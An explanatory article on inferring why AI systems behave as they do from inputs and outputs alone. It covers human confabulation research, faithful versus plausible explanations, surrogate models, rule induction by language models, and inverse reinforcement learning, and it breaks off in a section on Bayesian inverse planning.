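# Explaining AI Behaviour from Inputs and Outputs Alone, and the Risk of Confabulation

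## What it means to explain a system from its behaviour

Explaining a system from its behaviour means working out why it behaves as it does using only its inputs and outputs. People do this with one another, and biologists do it with animals. With artificial intelligence it is often the only option. A company may sell access to a model but keep the model itself private, and even engineers who can see every number inside a model can rarely tell from those numbers why it gave a particular answer. An observer therefore looks for patterns in the behaviour and proposes a rule, cause or goal that would account for them. This explanation needs testing, because it can fit everything the observer has seen and still be wrong about the system.

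Much of the recent work concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots, which take in text and give back text. A language model turns the input text into numbers, which pass through a series of layers. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, write this process as a chain. The first layer takes the input a₀ and computes a₁ = f₁(a₀), the second computes a₂ = f₂(a₁), and so on up to the last layer, whose result is the output. The intermediate numbers are the model's activations. Each layer's computation depends on the model's weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. A large model has billions of them. The output is a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The program picks a fragment, adds it to the input and runs the chain again until the answer is complete.

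### What an observer can know

We can know such a system at three levels. The shallowest is its policy, the full mapping from situations to actions. The next is its algorithm, the steps that turn an input into an output. The deepest is what the parts of the algorithm mean, for instance that one module holds the system's beliefs and another its preferences. Suppose a programmer has a robot's source code, but with every name replaced by a random string. The programmer can learn the algorithm by running the code and seeing which modules call which, but what each module is for remains a matter of interpretation. The word "preferences" may not even correspond to any one module, and may just be how onlookers summarise what the whole robot does.

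Black-box access means being able to see, and perhaps choose, a system's inputs and see its outputs, but nothing inside it. White-box access means being able to read the weights and activations as well. Unlimited black-box access would reveal the whole policy, because an observer could run the system on every input. In practice, observers see a small part of the policy and guess the rest, because a vocabulary of 50,000 text fragments allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different prompts that are 100 fragments long. White-box access to a language model reveals its algorithm, but only as billions of unlabelled numbers.

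Going from what a system computes to how it computes it takes a further guess. Suppose one program multiplies small whole numbers by repeated addition and another looks the answer up in a stored table. They always give the same answers, so asking them for products will never show which is which. Goals are even harder to infer, and there are proofs that even a system's complete policy does not determine them. What an observer can find out also depends on the interactions available. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which can be told apart with a magnet but not by looking at them, weighing them or picking them up.

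### Confabulation

An observer who fills such gaps with a good story is confabulating, which psychologists have long studied in people. The philosopher Bortolotti, in *Stranger than Fiction* (2017), notes that the word comes from the Latin *fabula*, a story. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* traces its use as the name of a medical symptom to Korsakoff's descriptions of patients with amnesia, and to Bonhoeffer, who in 1901 separated spontaneous, dreamlike confabulations from the kind that patients produce to cover a gap in memory. Bortolotti describes Henry, a man with damage to the frontal part of his brain, who correctly reports that he is married with four children but says his thirty-year marriage is four months old. When asked how he can have four children already, Henry answers that he and his wife adopted them, and he is not lying, because he believes what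 he says.

In the wider sense, to confabulate is to give a sincere account of some behaviour, built to fit what one has observed, without access to what produced it. The account may well be wrong, but someone without the relevant evidence can still reach the truth by accident, so Bortolotti prefers definitions based on missing evidence rather than falsehood. Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, traces the fault to the memory's causal history. A real memory depends on the past it represents, so a different past would have left a different memory, whereas a confabulated memory lacks that dependence even when it happens to be true.

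The most famous case comes from the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga's studies of patients whose surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain, to treat epilepsy. In these patients, an image on the left side of the visual field goes to the right hemisphere, which usually cannot speak. In Scientific American's *The Split Brain Revisited* (1998), Gazzaniga describes an experiment he ran with Joseph LeDoux. They showed a patient's right hemisphere a snow scene and the left hemisphere a bird's claw, then asked the patient to point to matching cards. The left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, picked a shovel, and the right hand picked a chicken. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* (Marinsek, Turner and colleagues, 2014), a review that Gazzaniga co-wrote, reports that when they asked why, the patient said the chicken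 matched the claw and the shovel was for mucking out the shed where chickens live. In another test, researchers instructed a patient's right hemisphere to stand up. The patient stood and explained that he was thirsty and wanted a drink.

The hemispheres are less completely separated than these stories suggest. *Visual integration across fixation* cites evidence that split-brain patients can detect and locate objects anywhere in the visual field and report them in speech. But detecting a picture is not enough to recognise it as a snow scene, so the chicken-shed answer still looks like a confabulation.

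Healthy people do something similar. In what looked like a consumer survey, Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, yet nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the interviewers raised it. In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which the experimenters had chosen to influence later answers. For example, learning "ocean-moon" was meant to make a student more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such cues, the word pairs raised the rate of expected answers from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs, but explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand, that their mothers used it, or that they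 liked the box.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked for their reasons apply a general theory of what tends to cause such a response, rather than looking up a record of what happened in their heads. The best support is a study by Nisbett and Bellows. Women read a job applicant's file in which the experimenters had varied five details, including whether the applicant had superb grades and whether she had spilled coffee at the interview. The readers rated her on four qualities and said how far each detail had swayed each rating. Outsiders who never saw the file guessed how such details would sway a rating. The two groups' answers correlated at between 0.77 and 0.99. Both groups were right about intelligence, where the readers' reports correlated with the real effects at 0.94 and the outsiders' guesses at 0.98. On liking, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' reports correlated at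 only −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the outsiders did no better.

This finding matters most for explaining machines. The readers seemed to explain themselves from the outside, much as a stranger would, and they were correct where common sense about causes happened to be correct. A correct explanation therefore does not show that whoever gave it had access to the cause. Nisbett and Wilson proposed a stricter standard, under which a report counts as awareness only if it is more accurate than an outside observer's guess.

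Their wider claim, that people have little or no access to such processes, drew heavy criticism. In the paper itself, they conceded that the details they varied may have been one influence among several, so a subject who named another may have been right, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Bortolotti adds that position might have made one pair of stockings look brighter, in which case "it was the brightest" was the shopper's real reason, even though the pair was not brighter. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objects that the test is confounded because it treats agreement between subjects and observers as evidence that subjects lack access. This objection is stronger for the intelligence ratings, since people who knew their own reasons would also agree with observers who guessed well, than for cases where both groups made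 the same mistakes. Other psychologists reanalysed the job-applicant data and found signs of access, and Wilson later granted that the 1977 claims had gone too far.

A Swedish team detected confabulation in individuals, where Nisbett and Wilson had mostly compared groups. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face, then asked for the reasons behind the choice. Participants noticed 13% of the swaps on the spot, and no more than 26% by the most generous count. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they had not made. Some cited a feature that only the swapped-in face had. Others gave a reason that fit only the face they had originally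 chosen, such as her smile, when the woman in the photograph they now held looked solemn. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap scored those explanations as no less confident, detailed or emotional than the rest. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's digest that later interviews ruled out the possibility that participants had noticed the swaps but were too shy to mention them. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, repeated the trick with jam and tea, and tasters noticed no more than a third of the swaps. They noticed no more than half even when cinnamon-apple jam was swapped for bitter grapefruit.

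Someone who explains an AI system through black-box access is roughly in the position of a split-brain patient's speaking hemisphere, which sees an action without seeing its cause and supplies a reason anyway. A model that explains its own answers may be no better placed. Sarkar (2024) argued in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that such an explanation is just more text prediction. Unlike the patient, an outside observer can know that the explanation is a guess and test it.

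### Predicting, causing and computing

The right test for an explanation depends on what the explanation claims, which everyday language leaves unclear. For example, "the model refused because the request mentioned poison" can mean that a rule predicts the outputs, that a feature of the input causes the output, or that the model computes its refusals in a certain way.

As a prediction, the sentence means that requests that mention poison get refused. An observer can test this rule through passive observation, by checking whether it holds for requests they did not use to form it. The rule can be useful even if mentioning poison doesn't cause the refusals, as long as it correlates with whatever does.

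As a claim about causes, the sentence commits the observer to more. The requests seen so far that mention poison may also have asked for help in hurting somebody, and the intent to harm may be what triggers the refusal. To separate the two, the observer has to change one and keep the other the same, for example by asking how to keep a dog away from rat poison. If the model answers, the mention of poison was not enough to cause a refusal. Black-box access is enough for this test if the observer can choose the inputs, but observing more requests without choosing them generally is not. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a proof by Bareinboim and others that for almost all causal models of the standard kind, observational data do not determine the effects of interventions.

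Claims about a single case need still more evidence. Evidence about what a change does in general does not settle what it would have done on one particular occasion, a rule Joshi and colleagues take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. Such claims are easier to test on machines than on people. An observer can give a language model the same request with one word changed, though the answer may vary from run to run, whereas nobody can send the stocking shoppers back to choose again.

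Read as a claim about computation, the sentence means that some part of the model registers poison and that this leads through later layers to the refusal. Evidence for this has to come from the model's internals, but activations that predict refusals don't necessarily cause them. Joshi and colleagues point out that something in an earlier layer may be driving both. If replacing those activations changes refusals, that shows the activations matter under the conditions tested, but not that they are *the* mechanism of refusal or that the result will hold for new kinds of prompt.

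### Plausible and faithful explanations

Researchers judge explanations of AI systems by two standards, plausibility and faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines a plausible explanation as one that convinces people and a faithful one as one that accurately reflects how the model reached its output. The stocking shoppers gave a plausible explanation when they cited sheerness, but if Nisbett and Wilson read their data correctly, the faithful explanation is an implausible one, the stockings' position on the table. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), these two standards are still the usual ones in the field.

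Jacovi and Goldberg think it is dangerous to confuse a convincing explanation with a faithful one, which matches the model's real reasoning. They give the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the program's real reasoning. In that case, a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. They also argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgements of an explanation's quality, because people who could tell whether it matched the model's reasoning would not have needed the explanation.

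An explanation's usefulness also doesn't show that it is accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that is supposed to highlight the words behind each of a model's answers. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model works.

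Many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg state this assumption without defending it, and the two multiplication programs show that it is not true in general. If it were, complete knowledge of a model's behaviour would be enough to determine how it reasons, and an observer with enough black-box access would not need to worry about confabulation.

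Complete faithfulness is probably impossible, because an explanation short enough for a person to read leaves things out and so will differ from what the model does on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and to ask where an explanation is faithful enough to use. The poison rule might describe a model's refusals well for questions about chemistry but badly for questions about detective novels, and an observer who offers the rule should know where it is accurate.

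## Producing candidate rules from examples of behaviour

An observer with black-box access usually starts with a record of inputs and outputs, such as a hundred loan applications with the system's yes or no beside each, and tries to turn it into a rule short enough to read. Programs can do this by fitting a simple formula to the system's answers, by searching through a set of possible rules, by having a language model write a rule, or by rewriting a description until the system responds to it. The result is a candidate explanation, which accounts for the behaviour seen so far but has not yet been tested.

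### Surrogate models

A surrogate model is a simple, readable model fitted to imitate a complex one. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, the best-known way to build one, to explain single decisions by classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories. For example, a classifier might label online posts as being about atheism or Christianity. To explain the label for one post, LIME makes thousands of copies with random words missing and records the probability of "atheism" that the classifier gives each copy. It then fits a formula to approximate these probabilities by assigning every word a weight and adding up the weights of the words present. Copies that keep most of the original post count for more in the fitting, because the formula only needs to be accurate for posts like this one.

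In symbols, let x be the original post, z an altered copy, and z′ the list of words that z still contains. The classifier's probability for the copy is f(z) and the formula's prediction is g(z′). LIME looks for the g that minimises

Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g),

where the sum runs over all the altered copies. The weight πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between copy and original grows, and σ sets how slowly it shrinks. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. For text, it simply forbids formulas that use more than a chosen number of words, so the output is a short list of words with positive or negative weights.

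Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a classifier that correctly classified 94% of the posts held back for testing. For one post, the words with the most weight included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier had learned a quirk of its data, which could not be seen from its accuracy score.

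A formula of this kind can only express some explanations. For images, LIME hides patches instead of words. It therefore cannot explain a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", because the colour is in every patch. Adding up weights also works badly when words matter in combination, as "not" and "good" do. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the formula fits the altered copies and showing users the result. LIME is one of many possible designs. In *bLIMEy*, Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and Hepburn (2019) split surrogate methods into interchangeable parts, such as how to alter the input and which simple model to fit, and argued that each choice affects what the explanation can show.

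Other surrogates imitate a whole model rather than its behaviour around one input. *From Task Supervision to Natural-Language Rules through Global Explanation Spaces* (2026) replaces a learned numerical mapping with a decision tree, a branching series of questions, and turns each of the tree's seven end points into a rule in ordinary language. The tree accounts for only 69% of the variation in the mapping's predictions, even on the inputs used to fit it. The rules are easy to read, but they describe the tree, whose predictions often differ from the mapping's.

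### Searching for rules and writing them

Another approach is to fix the form of the rules in advance, generate rules of that form, and discard any that contradict the examples. Microsoft Excel's FlashFill works out text edits from a few examples in this way. According to *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026), such systems have traditionally relied on a small, hand-designed programming language. This keeps the search manageable but excludes every rule that the language cannot express.

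Every rule that survives the search fits the recorded examples, but this is little evidence that the rule is correct if the examples are one-sided. *ALBI* (2026) describes a task in which Popper, a program that searches for logical rules, had to recover a standard method for analysing computer code. None of the examples showed a case where the rules should not apply, so Popper could not distinguish the correct rules from ones that were too broad. It returned a solution that relied on coincidences in the data and would fail on larger programs. Google's language model Gemini produced the standard rules at the first attempt, presumably because it had learned them from textbooks.

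A language model can write a rule when given only the examples and a request. It can use any concept it has words for, and it often finds a good candidate quickly. In ALBI, a language model proposes rules, a program tests them, and the failures constrain the next proposal. On one puzzle, ALBI took one or two rounds, while Popper needed 10 refinements and almost 20 minutes.

However, a language model's rule is not guaranteed to fit the examples. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) reports an experiment in which a language model sorted objects according to a hidden rule and also stated its guess at the rule. In a sample of the harder cases, the stated rule agreed with the model's sorting 95.5% of the time, but had on average only a 76.6% chance of fitting the examples the model had already seen.

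Researchers often have a language model write rules that a computer can run. *RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026) does this for tasks such as classifying text or finding names in it. The language model writes the rules from examples, which can be the recorded inputs and outputs of an existing model. RuleChef then tests the rules on held-back examples and returns the failures to the language model, which patches the rules. *Causality by Abstraction* (2026) applies a similar loop to systems whose inputs and outputs change over time. The language model writes a set of rules and uses them to invent a new input, a simulator shows what the system would do with it, and the language model revises the rules.

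### Describing what an image classifier responds to

Rules about named fields or words don't help explain an image classifier, because its inputs are pixels. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) searches for a description in words instead. It needs only the probability that the classifier gives to one category, not the category's name.

The search begins with the phrase "a picture of a random object". An image generator draws a picture from the phrase, and the classifier scores it. UNBOX compares the score with a running average of earlier scores and turns the result into a stock instruction, such as to keep going with small adjustments or to try a different subject. One language model uses the instruction to suggest changes, and a second rewrites the phrase in at most 20 words. UNBOX also tests single words from the most successful phrases and keeps the five that score highest.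 The search stops when the classifier puts ten pictures in a row in the target category, or after 1,000 rounds, which would take about four hours.

Carnemolla and colleagues checked the words by measuring how close they were in meaning to the category's real name. The words scored 0.64 and 0.49 on two classifiers, while random words scored 0.03, so the search does find the right kind of object. But a person would also guess the category's name without studying the classifier, and a match does not show which features the classifier relies on. To recognise a dog sled, for example, it might rely on the huskies, the snow or the sled.

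The Waterbirds dataset consists of photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds that usually, but not always, match the type of bird. Carnemolla and colleagues had another model describe the generated pictures that scored highest, and the common terms included "branch" for land birds and "water" for waterbirds. These terms might only reflect the image generator, which will often add a pond when prompted for a duck. However, when the researchers used the terms to sort the training photographs into groups and trained a new classifier to do well on every group, it was right 88.6% of the time on its worst group. This suggests that the terms had identified a background that mattered.

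*Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) ranks concepts by how much they affect a classifier's output. A person supplies the concepts, so the method does not write descriptions itself. For the concept "smiling", a model trained on pictures and text finds 50 photographs that match the word and locates the matching region in each, in this case the mouth. The method then covers that region and runs the classifier on both versions. The concept's score for one photograph is M(x) − M(x̃), where M is the classifier's probability for a category, x is the original and x̃ is the covered version. If the probability of "male" falls from 0.9 to 0.6 when the mouth is covered, the score is 0.3. The concept's overall score is the average over the photographs, adjusted downwards if the scores vary a lot.

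Tokas and colleagues used Hide and Seek on ten programs that write captions for photographs, with 79 everyday objects as the concepts. In nine of the programs, ties were among the 20 objects that most encouraged male words, and in seven, cakes were among the 20 that most encouraged female words. On photographs of faces, the method's rankings of concepts had correlations of 0.42 to 0.62 with reference rankings, better than rival methods. The reference rankings, like the method's own, came from covering parts of images, which may have favoured Hide and Seek, so Tokas and colleagues ran a further experiment to address this. The method cannot handle concepts with no location, such as lighting, or find causes that are missing from the list of concepts it is given.

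### Rule writing when the true rule is known

With most AI systems, nobody knows the true rule, so it is hard to say how often these methods find it. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by training 720 small language models on made-up rules. Each model answers yes or no to a question about ten named fields, half of which take two values and half of which take numbers. In one version, the question is whether to buy a car, and the fields include its brand, colour, price and condition. The hidden rule is a random decision tree that depends on one to four of the fields. Under a two-field rule, for example, the answer might be yes for used cars under $15,000 and new cars under $40,000. Zhong and colleagues kept only models that followed their rule on more than 95% of new inputs.

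OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then received ten random inputs with the model's answers and wrote a rule, which GPT-4.1 applied to 90 other inputs. For comparison, a rule search generated 200,000 random decision trees, discarded those that contradicted any of the ten examples, and predicted answers by a vote among the rest. A still simpler method, nearest neighbour, copied the answer of the most similar example without writing a rule. The table gives the results for the 240 models that were not trained to explain themselves.

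| Fields in the hidden rule | Accuracy of the language model's rule | Accuracy of rule search | Accuracy of nearest neighbour | Share of the correct fields that the language model named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4% | 97.3% | 72.8% | 95.0% |
| 2 | 83.9% | 86.6% | 67.4% | 75.4% |
| 3 | 64.5% | 66.2% | 61.1% | 39.4% |
| 4 | 57.2% | 58.2% | 59.0% | 27.5% |
| Average | 75.0% | 77.1% | 65.1% | 59.3% |

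Guessing would give the right prediction about half the time. For one-field rules, the language model nearly always found the field and predicted well. For four-field rules, it predicted no better than copying the nearest example would. About half of the fields it named were wrong, compared with 60% if it had named fields at random. The prompt asked for only the rule, so the model's answers didn't show how many other rules fitted the examples equally well.

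The rule search had a large advantage because it was given the form of the hidden rule, a decision tree. It still beat the language model by only two points on average, which is within the margin of error. Giving the language model readings from inside the trained models helped by a few points at most, so the examples seem to have been the main obstacle.

### How many wrong rules fit ten examples

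Some arithmetic shows why. Suppose that all ten fields are yes/no, which is simpler than in Pando. There are 20 one-field rules, because each field can count for a yes or against it. For three fields, there are 120 ways to choose the fields and eight combinations of values they can take. A rule can answer yes or no to each combination, which gives 2⁸ = 256 rules per choice and 120 × 256 = 30,720 in all. (Some of these ignore one or more of their three fields, but about 26,000 use all of them.)

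Suppose half the true answers are yes and half are no. A rule unrelated to the true one will match each answer with probability 1/2, and all ten with probability 1/1,024. We should therefore expect 20/1,024, or about 0.02, wrong one-field rules to fit the examples. The expected number rises to 0.7 for two fields, 30 for three and about 13,400 for four. So a one-field rule that fits is probably the right one, but an observer who finds a three-field rule that fits has picked one of about thirty.

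Some wrong rules are close to the true one. A rule that gives the wrong answer for only one of the eight combinations has a 26% chance of matching all ten examples, but it also predicts well. Such rules help explain why accuracy in Pando falls gradually instead of dropping to 50% at three fields.

Even knowing the right fields would not be enough. Ten random examples miss about two of the eight possible combinations of values for three fields, and more than eight of the 16 for four fields. Someone who knew the four correct fields would still have to guess on about half of new inputs, and would be right about 74% of the time overall. A better rule writer could not fill in the missing combinations, because the examples do not contain them and Pando's rules are random, so general knowledge does not help.

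More examples do help. Each new one halves the number of unrelated rules that survive, so the 30 wrong three-field rules fall to about one after 15 examples. Near misses take longer to rule out. Chan and Cotterell use a guarantee that goes back to a 1987 paper on Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. If a rule had probability p before anyone saw the evidence, and it fits N random examples, then its error rate is at most

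(ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)) / N,

where δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. If we treat all 30,720 rules as equally likely and want 95% confidence, ten examples give a limit of 133%, which is no limit at all. Guaranteeing an error rate of 5% or less would take 267 examples. This is a worst case, and fewer will often do.

### Choosing the examples

An observer who can choose the inputs needs far fewer examples. The best input is one on which the rules that still fit the earlier examples disagree. If half of them predict yes and half predict no, either answer eliminates half, and 15 such inputs would be enough to single out one rule from 30,720. Pando's examples were random, and Zhong and colleagues note that random inputs often miss informative branches of the larger trees.

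Chan and Cotterell built a system in which a language model proposes many programs that fit the examples so far. The system then requests the output for whichever input is expected to reduce its uncertainty the most. They tested it on 1,114 short Python functions. Each output was guaranteed to provide 0.70 to 0.99 bits of information, where one bit is enough to halve the possibilities, compared with 0.31 to 0.52 bits for inputs chosen at random or for variety. The system needed fewer rounds than other ways of choosing inputs, but its final answers were about as accurate. Choosing inputs well could not help when the language model had never proposed the right program or had become confident in a wrong one too early.

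Testing only inputs that fit a guessed rule can be worse than testing inputs chosen at random. In the 1960s, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a hidden rule and let them test other triples. Many guessed "even numbers going up by two" and tried triples such as 8, 10, 12. These all passed, because the true rule was any three increasing numbers. Only a triple that broke the guessed rule, such as 1, 2, 3, could have shown that the guess was too narrow. Similarly, an observer who thinks a model refuses requests that mention poison, and who tests only such requests, will not learn that it also refuses requests about explosives.

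Language models make this mistake too. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) gave 12 models a version of Wason's game with words. The first three examples came from a narrow category, such as vertebrates, when the true rule was a broader one, such as animals. The best model found the rule in 75% of games, and it expected a pass on only 27% of its tests. Most of the models not trained to reason at length before answering expected a pass on 66% to 82% of their tests, and the best of them found the rule in only 41% of games. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that telling models to look for counterexamples raised their average success rate at a number game from 42% to 56%.

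### The pull of familiar stories

When several rules fit the examples, a language model tends to pick a plausible one. This often helps, because real systems often behave sensibly. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Variable names provide priors*, had five language models predict numbers in 20 scientific datasets, with and without column names. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. The names raised the typical score by 0.34 when the models had five examples, but by only 0.04 when they had 100. Attaching the names to the wrong columns removed almost all of the benefit, even with five examples.

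In one set of tasks, two inputs always had the same value, so the examples could not show which input did what. The models' predictions followed the names instead, and swapping the names reversed the predicted relationship. When the researchers added examples that contradicted the names, the predictions moved towards those examples only gradually. Rules based on names have the same weakness as the reasons that Nisbett and Wilson's subjects gave for their own behaviour. They tend to be wrong where the system has learned to use an odd cue, such as the word "Posting".

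Language models also favour some forms of rule over others. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which language models had to work out which objects activate a machine. The models reliably found rules of the form "this object *or* that one", but failed on rules that required both objects together. Human adults have a similar bias.

More evidence corrects a bias only if it distinguishes the favoured rule from the true one. If a rule writer initially rates a familiar rule nine times as likely as the true one, it should still do so after any number of examples that fit both. Chan and Cotterell prove that an idealised version of their system settles on a wrong answer exactly when some wrong answer is initially rated more likely than the true one and is not ruled out by any question. They found that this was common in practice, because the programs that the language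 models rated most likely were correct much less often than the models' probabilities implied.

An observer can test how much the names contribute by replacing them with meaningless codes and asking the language model for the rule again. On one of *ALBI*'s tasks, Gemini found a correct rule with eight conditions on its first attempt when the names were meaningful. With codes, it still found a correct rule, but it needed four attempts and 18 conditions. If a rule appears only when the names are visible, it may have come from what the language model had already learned about cars or loans rather than from the system's behaviour.

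## Inferring goals from observed choices

A rule describes what a system does, while a goal describes what it is trying to bring about. Suppose a delivery robot always goes round a lawn instead of across it. An observer could describe this with the rule "it turns left at the gate", which becomes useless once someone moves the gate. The goal "it avoids grass" predicts what the robot will do even in gardens it has never entered, though those predictions will be wrong if the observer has inferred the wrong goal.

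Economists have inferred people's preferences from their choices for decades, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains why this is useful. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily and has rarely changed the tax by much, so past data could not show what a cut would do. Economists inferred Danish drivers' preferences from the cars they bought and sold, then computed what the same drivers would do under a lower tax. Google has applied the idea to 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The inferred preferences improved route recommendations by 16% to 24%.

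### States, actions and rewards

The usual framework is the Markov decision process, a mathematical description of an agent making one choice after another. At each step the agent is in a state, such as a robot's position, and takes an action, such as turning left. Transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state. "Markov" means these chances depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A reward function gives each action in each state a number, high for what the agent seeks and low for what it avoids. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward one step away is worth 90% of the same reward now.

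A good action may have a poor immediate reward, as when the robot takes a detour to reach a charger. The value of an action therefore includes what it leads to:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a in state s, p(s′ | s, a) is the chance of ending up in state s′, and V(s′) is the value of the best action available there. The definition is circular, but a computer can start with a guess for every V and apply the formula repeatedly until the values stop changing. An agent that pursues the reward perfectly always takes the action with the highest Q.

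### Working backwards from behaviour

Reinforcement learning searches for a policy that earns a lot of reward under a given reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, infers the reward function from observed behaviour. The observer proposes a reward function, computes what an agent pursuing it would do, compares this with the observed behaviour, and adjusts the function to reduce the mismatch, repeating these steps until the match is as close as possible.

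Suppose the robot takes two minutes to cross the lawn and five to go round by the path. The observer first proposes that the robot only wants to save time, with a reward of −1 per minute. A robot with this goal would cross the lawn, but in the record it always takes the path. So the observer adds a penalty, c, for crossing grass. The total reward is now −2 − c for the lawn and −5 for the path, so the robot will take the path whenever c is more than 3. Penalties of 4 and 4,000 both fit the record. If a closed gate later makes the path take 12 minutes and the robot crosses the lawn, c must also be less than 10. The observer therefore learns the most from situations in which goals conflict, and may learn very little from a long record of easy choices.

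Real problems take much more computation, because each newly proposed goal means solving the whole decision process again. A robot described by only six measurements, each with ten possible levels, has a million possible states.

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried the method on language models whose reward function they knew. Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a program trained on human judgements scores the model's outputs and training favours high scores. Joselowitz and colleagues used a score for toxic language to train two small models, with 70 million and 410 million weights, and then tried to recover the score from what the models wrote. Here the state is the text so far and the action is the next fragment of text. The researchers looked for a reward function that rated the trained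 model's harmless outputs above toxic ones from the untrained model. The function took its input from the untrained model's activations, so the method needed more than black-box access.

The recovered functions correctly sorted 84% and 89% of 500 held-out sentences into toxic and harmless. This was slightly better than the original reward function, so the recovered functions were good at detecting toxicity but were not exact copies, which would have made the same mistakes as the original. Training the smaller model with the recovered function reduced its rate of toxic outputs from 12.4% to 6.2%, while training with the original reduced it to 6.7%.

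For the smaller model, eight versions of the recovered function performed about equally well but scored sentences quite differently. Some gave harmless sentences large positive scores, and others gave toxic sentences large negative ones. Joselowitz and colleagues see this variety as a strength, since a developer can choose the version that suits the task, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to know which reward shaped the model. The test was also easy, because the researchers knew that toxicity was what mattered and chose their examples accordingly.

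### Agents that make mistakes

If the robot crosses the lawn even once when the path takes five minutes, no penalty fits the whole record. Most methods therefore assume that the agent is noisily rational, meaning that it usually takes the better action but sometimes a worse one. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(β times its value):

P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ available in that state. The number β measures how closely choices follow values. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it takes the best action almost every time.

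Suppose the robot takes the path, route A, on 80 trips out of 100 and crosses the lawn, route B, on the other 20. Dividing one probability by the other cancels the sum and leaves

P(A) / P(B) = exp(β(Q_A − Q_B)) = 80/20 = 4,

so β(Q_A − Q_B) = ln 4, or about 1.39. The record determines this product but neither of its factors. With the values above, Q_A − Q_B is c − 3. If the penalty c is 13, the path is better by 10 and β is 0.14, which describes a strong preference pursued carelessly. If c is 4, the path is better by only 1 and β is 1.39, which describes a weak preference pursued carefully. Both accounts predict 80 trips in 100. A hundred trips leave the product uncertain, somewhere between about 0.9 and 1.9, and a million trips would pin it down without favouring either account.

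Observing the robot in another situation can distinguish these two explanations. When the closed gate makes the path take 12 minutes, the careless robot with the strong preference should still take it on about 60% of trips, and the careful robot with the weak preference on about one trip in 4,000. This test assumes that the robot is equally careful in both situations. It also works only because we fixed the penalty for a minute at 1. If we multiply the penalties for a minute and for grass by ten and divide β by ten, every prediction stays the same.

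Choices can show how much an agent cares about grass compared with time, but not how much it cares about either. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) therefore scale the sizes of an agent's preferences to add up to one, and report only relative priorities. The ambiguity gets much worse if the agent may also err in ways the formula does not describe. A theorem about planners, the processes that turn goals into actions, makes this precise.

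Even when β is known, it can be interpreted in more than one way. Rawat and Rust show that economists derive the same formula for an agent that never makes a mistake but knows things the observer does not. For example, the robot might cross the lawn only when the grass is dry. Its behaviour would be perfectly consistent, but it would look careless to an observer who has no record of the weather.

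### Ranking goals instead of choosing one

The search for a single best reward function hides how many others fit nearly as well. Bayesian inverse planning keeps all the candidates and gives each a probability. It starts with how likely each goal seemed beforehand and multiplies this by the probability that an agent with that goal would have acted as observed:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal).

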